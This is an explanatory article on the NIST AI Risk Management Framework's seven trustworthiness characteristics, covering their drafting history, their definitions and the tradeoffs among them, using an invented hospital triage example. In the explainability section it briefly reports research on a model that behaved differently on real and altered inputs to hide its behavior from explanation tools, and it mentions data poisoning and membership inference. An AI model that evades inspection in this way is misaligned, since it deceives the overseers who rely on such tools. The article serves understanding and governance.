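# The seven trustworthiness characteristics in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

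## How NIST arrived at seven characteristics, 2020 to 2023

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency for measurement science and technical standards, released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. In it, NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The first four are "valid and reliable", "safe", "secure and resilient" and "accountable and transparent". The other three are "explainable and interpretable", "privacy-enhanced" and "fair with harmful bias managed".

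NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) divides the framework into two parts. Part 1 covers how to think about AI risk, who the guidance is for, and the seven characteristics. Part 2 is the Core, a list of outcomes under four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and culture of risk management across an organization. Map covers the setting where a system will operate and the risks that come with it. Measure covers assessing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers ranking and acting on them.

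NIST addresses the framework to "AI actors", a term it takes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for people and organizations with an active role in an AI system's life cycle, such as developers and deployers. It describes AI systems as socio-technical, meaning that human behavior and social setting affect how they work and what harm they do, so the same model can carry different risks with a different operator. Throughout a system's life, AI actors check it against technical, legal and ethical standards, a process called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The framework and its companion material are on NIST's Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center (AIRC), a website that now carries a notice that a revised version is in progress.

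### What Congress asked for

NIST wrote the framework on instructions from Congress. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, gave NIST's director two years to "work to develop" and periodically update a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, in collaboration with public and private organizations (15 U.S.C. § 278h-1). NIST released version 1.0 twenty-five days after the two years ended. The wording arguably allows this, since it sets a deadline for working on the framework but not for publishing it.

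Congress also required NIST to provide standards, methods and best practices for developing trustworthy systems, assessing their trustworthiness and reducing their risks. The framework had to include case studies and align with international standards where appropriate, and it could not require anyone to use a specific technology product. The important instruction for the seven characteristics was to "establish common definitions and characterizations for aspects of trustworthiness". Congress named twelve aspects: explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. It left the list open by adding "other properties" common across all sectors.

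Nine of the twelve are recognizable in the names of the final seven characteristics. Robustness has no heading, and NIST treats it as contributing to validity. Verification appears only as part of TEVV (test, evaluation, verification, and validation). Ethics is not on the list, and NIST did not explain the omission in the final text. It had written in 2021, however, that no objective standard for ethical values exists, which would make a common definition hard to supply.

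NIST also added reliability, resilience and accountability. Accountability is the largest addition because it concerns who answers for a system's results, whereas Congress had asked only for transparency. All three policy documents that NIST consulted in 2021 included accountability: the OECD's AI principles, the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and Executive Order 13960 on the US government's own use of AI.

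### Characteristics and principles in 2021

NIST began by trying to clarify what "trustworthiness" means. In March 2021 it sponsored a workshop whose organizing committee was asked to explore the concept's attributes instead of starting from a definition. The National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021) summarizes the workshop.

NIST published its first list on 29 July 2021, in a request for information in the Federal Register (2021). It proposed eight characteristics: accuracy; explainability and interpretability; reliability; privacy; robustness; safety; security, with resilience in parentheses; and mitigation of unintended or harmful bias. It listed transparency, fairness and accountability separately, as principles. NIST asked the public what was missing from each group, and conceded that defining trustworthiness in a testable way "remains a work in progress".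 It later extended the deadline for responses from 19 August to 15 September (NIST, 2021).

The request did not make clear what separated a characteristic from a principle. NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a draft white paper of 15 October, was an attempt to answer that. NIST now treated explainability and interpretability as two properties, which made twelve in all, and sorted them into three categories according to how far a machine could measure them:

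- Technical attributes were those that an automated process could measure without much human input. A developer can calculate a false positive rate, for example, and write a maximum into the system's requirements.
- Socio-technical attributes needed a person's judgment. NIST's example for safety was the US Food and Drug Administration, which convenes experts to decide whether a medical device is safe enough by the standards of the field and the expectations of society.
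- Guiding principles were statements of what a society values. NIST thought that nobody could measure them consistently across domains, because they depend too much on context. Engineers would have to translate them into requirements case by case.

The boundaries between the categories shifted within the paper that introduced them. NIST first gave privacy as an example of a guiding principle and transparency as an example of how people perceive a system. In the detailed lists that followed, it classed privacy as a socio-technical attribute and transparency as a guiding principle.

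NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, published on 13 December 2021, did not settle this, since it contained no list of characteristics and referred to the October taxonomy only in a footnote. NIST used it to propose the other half of the framework: the Core, with its four functions, and Profiles, which apply the framework to a particular sector or use. NIST modeled this structure on its existing frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy.

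### Three classes in the first draft

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), released as an initial draft on 17 March, sorted the properties into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. Each class contained the same properties as in the October lists. The last column below shows where NIST put each property in the second draft, five months later.

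| Class in March 2022 | How NIST defined the class | Properties | Heading in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical characteristics | Under the direct control of designers and developers; measurable by standard evaluation criteria | Accuracy, reliability, robustness | Valid and reliable |
| | | Resilience or machine learning security | Secure and resilient |
| Socio-technical characteristics | How people use and perceive AI systems; not yet measurable by an automated process | Explainability, interpretability | Explainable and interpretable |
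| | | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced |
| | | Safety | Safe |
| | | Managing bias | Fair and bias is managed |
| Guiding principles | Broader social norms and values | Fairness | Fair and bias is managed |
| | | Accountability, transparency | Transparent and accountable |

The draft Core treated the classes differently. Under Measure, NIST listed all nine technical and socio-technical characteristics as properties that an organization should evaluate in its systems, but none of the three guiding principles. Under Map, an organization was to describe potential harms in terms of the characteristics and then align them with the principles. An organization following the March draft would therefore have tested a system for bias but treated fairness as a value to keep in mind.

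NIST published a copy of this draft with margin notes from Avanade, a technology consultancy. Avanade's reviewer argued that privacy is an outcome, not a characteristic, because people expect a system to respect their privacy, not to be private itself. By the same reasoning, mitigating bias is a pursuit, and the characteristic would be fairness. The reviewer also wanted NIST to clearly distinguish security (the ability to prevent misuse and attack) from resilience (the ability to keep operating through a failure or an attack). In March, NIST had used the two words almost interchangeably.

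### One list in the second draft

NIST released the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) on 18 August. It introduces the characteristics with the words "Trustworthy AI is:" and lists the same seven as the final text, except that the fairness entry reads "fair and bias is managed" and comes third, between "safe" and "secure and resilient". The draft also dropped the three classes. *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, counted this among the draft's most significant changes, and the trade outlet FedScoop described the new treatment of the characteristics as a simplification.

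NIST gave no specific reason for dropping the classes, saying only in the second draft that it had incorporated feedback. Some of the new text matches Avanade's notes. NIST now called security and resilience "related but distinct" and defined them separately. But Avanade was one commenter among many, and NIST did not attribute the change to anyone.

The classes in the March draft showed readers which properties a test team might check with automated metrics and which needed a panel of people. They also showed that developers had direct control over the first kind. The August list drops the classes and puts accuracy-type measurements and social judgments side by side without distinguishing them. It also mixes ends with means, as Avanade's reviewer complained in notes on the second draft. If the characteristics are categories of risk, the reviewer argued, then safety and privacy fit, but transparency,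 security and resilience look more like controls that reduce risk. NIST had observed in its October 2021 paper that people often treat transparency as a means to something else, such as accountability, which gives the complaint some support.

Even so, the old division between technical and socio-technical characteristics was probably less clear than it seemed. NIST had acknowledged in the March draft that the right threshold even for accuracy, the most technical property, was "highly context-dependent". Someone has to decide how many false positives are tolerable in a cancer screening tool or a spam filter, and a metric can't make that decision. In March, NIST wrote that human judgment must be employed in choosing metrics and thresholds for the socio-technical characteristics. In August, it applied the same sentence to every characteristic. By January 2023, it had softened "must" to "should"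 and added that all the characteristics are socio-technical attributes.

The single list also turned fairness, accountability and transparency from a separate class into characteristics of a trustworthy system, on the same terms as accuracy or safety. It put fairness under the same heading as the management of bias, which the March draft had placed in a different class from fairness.

### From the second draft to the final text

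NIST took comments on the second draft until 29 September 2022 and held its third workshop on 18 and 19 October. According to NIST's release announcement, the whole process took 18 months and produced about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organizations. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page says the contributors came from private industry, academia, civil society and government. NIST published the comments on its website. Neither the announcement nor the executive summary links any comment to a particular change of wording, so readers must mostly infer the reasons for the last round of edits.

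NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the final text's chapter on the characteristics, replaces "Trustworthy AI is:" with a statement that characteristics of trustworthy AI systems "include" the seven. The August wording read like a definition, under which a system that lacked one of the seven would not count as trustworthy. That reading conflicted with NIST's statement in the same draft that the characteristics in any single guidance document matter more or less depending on the situation. "Include" removes the conflict and fits the open-ended list that Congress wrote. NIST also added to the final text that "rarely do all characteristics apply in every setting", but it did not explain why it changed the verb.

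Fairness moved from third place to last, and the other six kept their order. NIST documented no reason for this either. NIST did not present the list as a ranking, so the new order alone is not evidence of a demotion. It set apart only two characteristics, "valid and reliable" as the base for the others and "accountable and transparent" as related to all of them.

The name of the fairness characteristic also changed, from "fair and bias is managed" to "fair with harmful bias managed". Avanade's reviewer had objected to the August phrase because "bias is managed" describes what someone else does to a system. The new phrase is more grammatical but does not resolve that objection, since someone must still manage the bias. The origin of "harmful" is clearer. NIST had used the word in the July 2021 request for information, and it said in both 2022 drafts that bias is not always negative. Restoring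 the word made the heading consistent with the text beneath it.

Other objections from the same reviewer had little visible effect. The reviewer thought "privacy-enhanced" sounded "like a marketing slogan" and proposed "privacy-protecting" or "privacy-respecting", but NIST kept its own term. The reviewer also argued that only people and organizations can be accountable, because a system cannot receive blame or penalties. NIST kept "accountable" but added a sentence saying that accountability and transparency also relate to processes inside an AI system and to its external setting, which addresses a small part of the objection.

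Two of the definitions changed in substance. In August NIST had listed "valid" first without defining it, and in January it added a definition of validation from an international standard on quality management. NIST also narrowed the definition of safety. Avanade had asked in the spring for safety to cover mental as well as physical health, and the second draft quoted a technical specification under which AI systems should not cause "physical or psychological harm" or endanger life, health, property or the environment. The final text cited the same specification but kept only the part about endangerment. NIST did not explain the change, and "health" may still cover psychological injury.

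## What the January 2023 framework says each characteristic means

A diagram in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) shows how the seven characteristics relate. "Valid and reliable" is at the base because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is shown as a vertical box because it relates to all the others. The other five appear side by side.

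On this view, a system that does its job badly is not trustworthy, however well it protects privacy. Doing the job well is not enough either, since NIST also calls accurate but opaque systems undesirable. The diagram may understate the importance of accountability, because NIST writes that trustworthy AI "depends upon accountability". That sounds like a second necessary condition, although NIST uses the term "necessary condition" only for "valid and reliable".

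An invented example illustrates the definitions. A hospital buys a model that reads each emergency department patient's vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. The model scores each patient and flags those with high scores for urgent care. A triage nurse sees the flags and decides which patients a doctor should see first. The developer is a software company, and the hospital is the deployer and has its own evaluators.

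Most of the formal definitions come from *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). NIST quotes its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety, and adapts its definition of resilience.

NIST calls trustworthiness "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum" and did not adopt the ISO/IEC vocabulary's definition, which is the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". ISO/IEC include measurability in verifiability, whereas NIST's description allows for characteristics that nobody yet knows how to measure.

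### Valid and reliable

NIST uses four terms under this heading. The last column shows what each would mean for the hospital.

| Term | Meaning | Source | Question for the hospital's evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use | ISO 9000:2015 | Do the flags pick out the patients who need urgent care in this emergency department? |
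| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 | Does the model produce a usable score on every shift, for as long as the hospital uses it? |
| Accuracy | Closeness of results to the true values, or to values that people accept as true | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 | How many flagged patients were not urgent, and how many urgent patients got no flag? |
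| Robustness | Maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 | Do the results hold up in a flu epidemic, or after the laboratory changes its equipment? |

NIST says its definition of reliability comes from "the same standard" as its definition of validation but cites a different one, an error that does not affect the meaning.

Validity depends on a system's purpose, so a model can be accurate and still not be valid. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), also known as NIST SP 1270, describes a health care case in which developers used patients' past medical costs to predict their future need for care. This severely underestimated the needs of groups without sufficient access to care, such as African Americans, because people who can't get treatment don't incur costs for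 it. If the hospital's model had learned from costs, it might predict costs very well and still prioritize the wrong patients.

Deciding what the true value is can make accuracy difficult to measure. The hospital could count a patient as urgent if two senior doctors say so afterwards, or if the patient entered intensive care within a day. The same model would probably get a different accuracy figure under each rule. Schwartz and colleagues list the lack of a reliable "ground truth" among the common problems in testing AI systems.

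NIST recommends that developers measure accuracy on test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and document the method. The measurements should cover false positive and false negative rates and how people and the system perform together. Developers may also need to break down results by segment, such as age group. After deployment, organizations should keep monitoring the system and prioritize the errors that do the most harm. In the hospital, a missed heart attack is worse than an unnecessary examination. People may need to step in where a system cannot detect its own errors.

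NIST extends the ISO/IEC definition of robustness by adding that a system in an unexpected setting should perform in ways that minimize potential harm to people.

### Safe

NIST says that AI systems should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. It does not say who defines the conditions. For the hospital's model, the developer might define them as adult patients, recent laboratory results and a nurse on duty. If the hospital then used the model on children and it missed a case of sepsis, the model would have endangered a child without clearly failing NIST's definition of safety.

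The evaluators would therefore need to examine the model and also check whether the developer wrote down the conditions and whether the department stays within them on a busy night. NIST's broader account of robustness partly addresses this problem, because it covers harm in settings that the developer did not expect.

The words "lead to a state" also leave it unclear whether the definition covers omissions. Emergency patients are often in danger before the model scores them, so a failure to flag one prolongs a danger that already exists. Excluding such failures would be odd, since the hospital relies on the model to help order the queue.

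NIST says safety improves through responsible design, development and deployment; clear information for deployers; responsible decisions by deployers and end users; and documentation of risks based on evidence from real incidents. More technical measures include simulation, testing in the domain of use, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut a system down or modify it. Risks of serious injury or death call for the most thorough risk management. NIST also tells organizations to learn from safety practice in fields such as transportation and health care. The hospital could run the model for a few months without showing staff its flags, compare those flags with the nurses' decisions, and make sure staff can switch it off.

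### Secure and resilient

NIST calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or if it can keep its functions and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. A system is secure if it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through protections that prevent unauthorized access and use. Common threats include adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker designs to cause errors), data poisoning (tampering with training data), and theft of models or training data. NIST refers readers to its existing cybersecurity guidance for defenses.

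Suppose the hospital laboratory's computers fail. A resilient system would warn the nurse that it has no recent results and hand over to ordinary triage, while a less resilient one might keep scoring patients from old data. Security covers someone breaking into the records and changing them, or copying the patient data behind the model. Evaluators would test resilience by disconnecting data feeds, and security by attempting an attack.

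NIST treats security and resilience as distinct, but says that security includes resilience and adds protocols to avoid, protect against, respond to or recover from attacks. It describes resilience both as withstanding an adverse event and as returning to normal function after one. A triage model that stops for an hour and then recovers is resilient in the second sense but possibly not in the first. An hour is a long time in an emergency department, so the hospital would have to specify which kind of resilience it requires.

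### Accountable and transparent

NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know it. These people include most of the hospital's patients, who would not know that a model had scored them. The information should suit the reader's role and knowledge. It can cover design decisions, training data, the model's structure and intended uses, and who made which deployment decisions and when.

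NIST gives no comparable definition of accountability. It says that accountability presupposes transparency, and that its relationship to risk differs between cultures, legal systems and sectors. ISO/IEC had already defined the term, with notes that separate two senses. For a system, accountability means that people can trace an action to the entity that performed it. For a person or organization, it is an obligation to answer for activities, accept responsibility and disclose the results. A reviewer of NIST's drafts objected that a system cannot be accountable, and this distinction would have helped NIST address the objection.

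To assess accountability and transparency, the hospital's evaluators would look for a log showing which version of the model scored each patient and who last changed the threshold for a flag. They would also look for a named person who answers for missed patients and a way for a patient's family to challenge what happened. NIST says such redress often requires transparency. It recommends keeping records of where training data came from and testing transparency tools with deployers. It also says developers and deployers should consider doing more where life or liberty is at stake, while taking into account the cost of these efforts and the need to protect proprietary information.

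A transparent system does not necessarily have the other characteristics, although NIST points out that they are hard to check in an opaque one. Schwartz and colleagues describe an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach women. Over 20 percent more men than women saw it, because advertising to women costs more and the algorithm minimized cost. The published code would have shown only that the algorithm minimized cost, so a regulator would also have needed to know about advertising prices to predict the result.

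### Explainable and interpretable

NIST distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system. Explainability concerns the mechanisms behind the system's operation and can answer "how" it made a decision. Interpretability concerns the meaning of the system's output, given what its designers built it to do, and can answer "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

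Suppose the hospital's model flags a patient. The log of the score, the data and the alert shows what happened. An account of how the model weighs blood pressure against laboratory results shows how it reached the score. The nurse mainly needs to know that the readings together suggest a serious infection, which is why the model flagged the patient, and that a flag means a doctor should come within minutes.

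For more detail, NIST refers readers to an earlier report from its own staff. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles for systems that need to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. This principle sets no standard of quality.
- Meaningful: the intended audience understands the explanation. A nurse and a software engineer would need different ones.
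- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

The principle of explanation accuracy is easy to confuse with decision accuracy. The hospital's model could correctly flag a patient with a heart attack but wrongly display "abnormal heart rhythm" as the reason, when the score depended on the patient's arrival by ambulance. A nurse who trusted that explanation might then overlook the next heart attack patient if that patient walked in.

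Inaccurate explanations can also be deliberate. Some tools explain an opaque model by feeding it slightly altered inputs and watching how the output changes. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a model behaved differently on real and altered inputs, which hid its overall behavior from the tool. One way to check an explanation is to remove the features it names as important and see whether the output changes as it should. In 2021 researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy, and Phillips and colleagues found little work on evaluating knowledge limits.

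The knowledge limits principle is arguably as much about safety as about explanation. A model that gives no score for a child because its developer built it for adults is staying within its "defined conditions". The hospital's evaluators could test this by entering children's records and incomplete records and counting how often the model still gives a score.

NIST explicitly bases this characteristic on the assumption that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output or put it in context. This is only partly convincing. A doctor who learned that a model ranked patients by expected cost would understand its output and have more reason for alarm. More information also does not always help people understand a model. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices in which people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps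 because the fuller version overloaded them.

### Privacy-enhanced

NIST describes privacy as the norms and practices that help safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity. These typically concern freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's control over facets of their identity, such as their body, data and reputation. NIST refers to its own Privacy Framework here and cites no ISO definition, although ISO/IEC have an entry for privacy.

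This describes what privacy is for but gives no property that an evaluator could measure, so two competent evaluators could test the hospital's model for different things. One might check whether staff who are not treating a patient can see the score. Another might check whether the model reveals something the patient never disclosed, such as a pregnancy inferred from blood tests. NIST singles out inference as a new risk from AI systems, which can identify individuals or work out private information about them.

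NIST says that anonymity, confidentiality and control should generally guide design choices. It suggests using privacy-enhancing technologies, removing identifying details and aggregating some outputs. The hospital could send its managers weekly totals of flags instead of patients' names. But the nurse has to know who the patient is, so anonymity is not possible at the point of care.

### Fair, with harmful bias managed

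NIST does not define fairness by a measurable property either. It says that fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity", and that standards of fairness are hard to define because perceptions differ among cultures and may shift with the application. Schwartz and colleagues similarly concluded that the mathematical metrics for demonstrating fairness are numerous, depend on context and do not reduce to one concise definition.

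NIST is more specific about bias, which it divides into three categories from SP 1270. All three can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

| Category | Where it comes from | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic | Institutional rules and practices that favor some groups over others | Patients who could rarely afford a doctor have short medical histories, so the model has less evidence that they are ill |
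| Computational and statistical | Systematic errors in data and algorithms, often from unrepresentative samples | The developer trained the model mostly on younger patients, so it misreads vital signs in the elderly |
| Human-cognitive | How people perceive information and use it to decide or to fill gaps | A nurse sees no flag and discounts a patient's obvious distress |

A test of the model alone would probably catch the problem with elderly patients. It would miss the nurse's mistake, because that happens after the model produces its output. It might also miss the effect of short medical histories if the hospital's own records had the same gaps. This is why Schwartz and colleagues criticize organizations that treat bias as a purely technical problem.

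Removing sensitive information from the data does not reliably prevent bias. Schwartz and colleagues note that a model can still infer race from a zip code, for example. Developers can instead adjust the training data, change the training process, or correct the outputs. None of these methods eliminates the risk of bias.

A system can also be unfair even after its bias has been managed. NIST explains that predictions can be somewhat balanced across demographic groups while the system remains inaccessible to people with disabilities or makes existing disparities worse. The hospital's model might have equal error rates for men and women and for every ethnic group, but if it relied on symptoms that patients enter on a touchscreen, a blind patient could still wait longer than anyone else. Schwartz and colleagues make the same point about US disability law, where a test may have excluded one disabled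 person even if the group's average results are equal. Evaluators would have to compare error rates between groups and watch how individual patients access the system.

### Properties outside the seven headings

The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists fifteen examples of trustworthiness characteristics, four of which have no clear place among NIST's headings and main definitions: authenticity, controllability, quality and usability. Controllability, which lets a person intervene in a system's functioning, does appear among NIST's safety practices. Usability is the more noticeable gap for the hospital, because an accurate flag is useless if the nurse can't find it on the screen. NIST's list also includes fairness and explainability, which are not among the fifteen.

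Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, developed a more detailed taxonomy of trustworthiness to complement the AI RMF. According to the news service Knowledgespeak, she drew on research papers, policy documents, interviews and an expert workshop in July 2022, a month before NIST first published the list of seven. The taxonomy is meant to help organizations assess how they build trustworthiness properties into their risk management. A finer list is useful because a single heading such as "valid and reliable" contains several properties that evaluators must test separately.

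### Metrics and thresholds

NIST sets no required metric or passing score for any of the seven characteristics. It says people should use judgment to choose the metrics and exact threshold values for each system. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST explains that there is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure trustworthiness, and that organizations can oversimplify or game the existing measures. The acceptable level of risk also depends heavily on the application, so NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance. It tells organizations to follow existing rules in their sector or, where none exist, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

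A calculation supports NIST's position. Suppose 100 patients arrive and 10 need urgent care. With a low threshold, the model flags 40 patients, including all 10 urgent ones. It is wrong about 30 patients, so its accuracy is 70 percent. With a high threshold, it flags 10 patients, of whom 7 are urgent. It wrongly flags 3 patients and misses 3 urgent ones, so its accuracy is 94 percent. Under a universal rule that triage models must be 90 percent accurate, only the high threshold would pass, although it is the more dangerous setting. Someone has to choose the threshold by weighing the missed patients against the nurses' time.

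Still, because the framework sets no numerical thresholds, two hospitals could choose very different ones and both say they follow it. Numerical rules are possible within a single field. Schwartz and colleagues cite US guidelines on hiring, which generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Even in hiring, courts disagree about which statistical tests a plaintiff must satisfy.

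Relying on judgment also brings back the problem of human bias. Schwartz and colleagues at NIST warn that human biases are usually unconscious, and that being aware of them does not ensure control over them. The people who set the hospital's threshold could share the blind spots of the people who built the model. NIST recommends involving subject matter experts and a broad set of interested parties, which should help if the hospital includes nurses and patients.

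NIST does set one limit for every system. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organization can manage the risk. The hospital would still have to decide how many missed patients amount to severe harm.

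## Tradeoffs among the characteristics

An organization that sets thresholds for all seven characteristics may find that it cannot meet them together. NIST expects tradeoffs in most systems and names four conflicts:

- Making a system more interpretable can make it less private.
- Predictive accuracy can conflict with interpretability.
- Privacy-enhancing techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which then affects decisions about fairness.
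- Accuracy can conflict with robustness, although both contribute to validity.

NIST cites no studies for any of these. It holds that analysis can reveal a tradeoff and its size but not how to resolve it, because the right choice depends on the values at stake in the setting. The organization should resolve it in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable", though NIST does not specify to whom. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), measurement gives managers a "traceable basis" for the decision, and their options range from recalibrating the system to removing it from use. The hospital with the triage model might record how many extra missed patients it would accept for stronger privacy, and who decided.

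### Interpretability and privacy

An explanation of a model's output can also reveal information about the people whose records trained the model. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested this with membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on its emergency patients' records, a successful attack could reveal that someone had been an emergency patient there.

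The researchers trained neural networks on six datasets and ran 100 attacks per dataset. Half the records in each test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right half the time. The attacker saw an explanation that scored how strongly each input feature influenced the output. Training tends to make a model's output stable around the records it learned from, so the influence scores for those records vary less. The attacker therefore guessed that records with low-variance scores were training records.

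This worked on shopping records with 600 features and on Texas hospital stays with 6,170 features. It failed on two image datasets and did no better than guessing on census records and on data about diabetic patients, which had fewer features. Overfitting, where a model memorizes its training data, probably explains much of the difference between the two hospital datasets. The Texas models were 98 percent accurate on training records but only 52 percent accurate on new ones, compared with 64 and 61 percent for the diabetes models.

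The amount of leakage also depended on the type of explanation. LIME and SmoothGrad, which explain a model by altering its inputs, leaked nothing that the attacker could use. Shokri and colleagues suspect this is because the altered inputs are unrealistic, which would also make the explanations less faithful. Explanations that show the user the most influential training records leaked far more. With some datasets, an attacker could reconstruct almost all the training data, and the records of minorities were at particular risk.

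An explanation did not help, however, when the attacker already had better information, such as the size of the model's error on each record. Explanations add the most risk when a developer otherwise releases only labels. Choosing a simpler model does not necessarily avoid the problem. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes a study in which membership inference succeeded more often against interpretable models, such as decision trees, than against black boxes.

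A similar conflict arises over the written reasoning that some language models produce before they answer. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) told models to use placeholders for private details in their reasoning. The models still used at least one real detail between 19 and 78 percent of the time, and anonymizing the reasoning made them significantly less useful. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) compared four models with reasoning on and off in 1,000 cases. With reasoning on, the leakage rate in final answers fell from 89.4 to 81.4 percent, but some reasoning revealed a sensitive conclusion that the final answer did not.

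These leaks expose data that a model handles during use, not its training data. Written reasoning may also poorly reflect how the model reached its answer. Even so, a developer who hides the reasoning to protect privacy removes information that a reviewer could have used.

### Accuracy and interpretability

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes that accuracy and interpretability usually conflict. In a 2019 article on high-stakes decisions, she argued that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data are structured and the features meaningful, as in a table of laboratory results. Developers can also find mistakes more easily in a model they understand, which can make the final system more accurate. Rudin objects to explaining black-box models afterwards because such an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, since an explanation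 that was could simply replace it.

In a recent comparison of medical screening models, an interpretable model was about as accurate as more complex ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which adds up visible contributions from individual features. It scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, a widely used complex model, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables. Both gaps are below 0.005, the threshold set in advance for a difference that matters. The interpretable model produced predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

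Others reply that interpretability does reduce accuracy in some settings. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks in drug research, where opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and decision lists. The loss in accuracy was limited, but even a small loss can matter at scale. If a hospital network saw 10,000 urgent patients a year, a model that caught one percentage point fewer would miss 100 more of them. The same review describes research on public policy problems that challenges both sides, since it found no direct tradeoff but also no inherent advantage for interpretable models in how well people could explain them.

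Rudin's argument is strongest for structured data, so it fits a triage model that uses vital signs and laboratory results. It is harder to apply to open-ended language tasks, where the leading systems are large neural networks that researchers can only partly explain. A hospital that wanted a model to read doctors' notes would probably face a harder choice between accuracy and interpretability.

### Privacy, accuracy and fairness

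Most research on this conflict concerns differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr is probability, ε is the privacy budget and δ is a small allowance for failure. A lower ε gives stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve this privacy in neural networks by limiting how far each training example can change the model (clipping) and then adding random noise.

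Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that differential privacy can reduce accuracy mainly for small groups. In one experiment, they trained a model to recognize handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the model recognized 97 percent of 8s and 99 percent of 2s, which had plenty of examples. With it, accuracy fell to 77 percent for 8s but only to 98 percent for 2s.

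This happens because a model needs larger corrections to learn from rare examples, and clipping removes more of a large correction. Early in training, the average correction for 8s was over four times as large as for common digits. The noise then easily obscures what is left of the corrections from a few examples. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93 percent, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise. The same pattern appeared in gender classification, where a model trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces.

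A later paper, *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025), tested several fairness measures on tabular and image data. Differential privacy widened the gap between groups on some datasets and measures but not others. Adjusting the training settings specifically for private models often gave a better compromise but did not reliably remove the disparity. It also weakened the privacy protection, because the choice of settings can reveal information about the data.

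The loss of accuracy also appears in language models. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from the start with differential privacy (ε = 2). They had it write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predates the articles, scored 39.1 percent.

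The automated checker often disagreed with human reviewers about individual claims, but the reviewers, too, found more false or unsupported claims from a privately fine-tuned model. In a further experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts over 15 passes through the training data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model did not learn even facts repeated that often. If a hospital has three patients with a rare disease, a strongly private model trained on its records would probably learn little about the disease.

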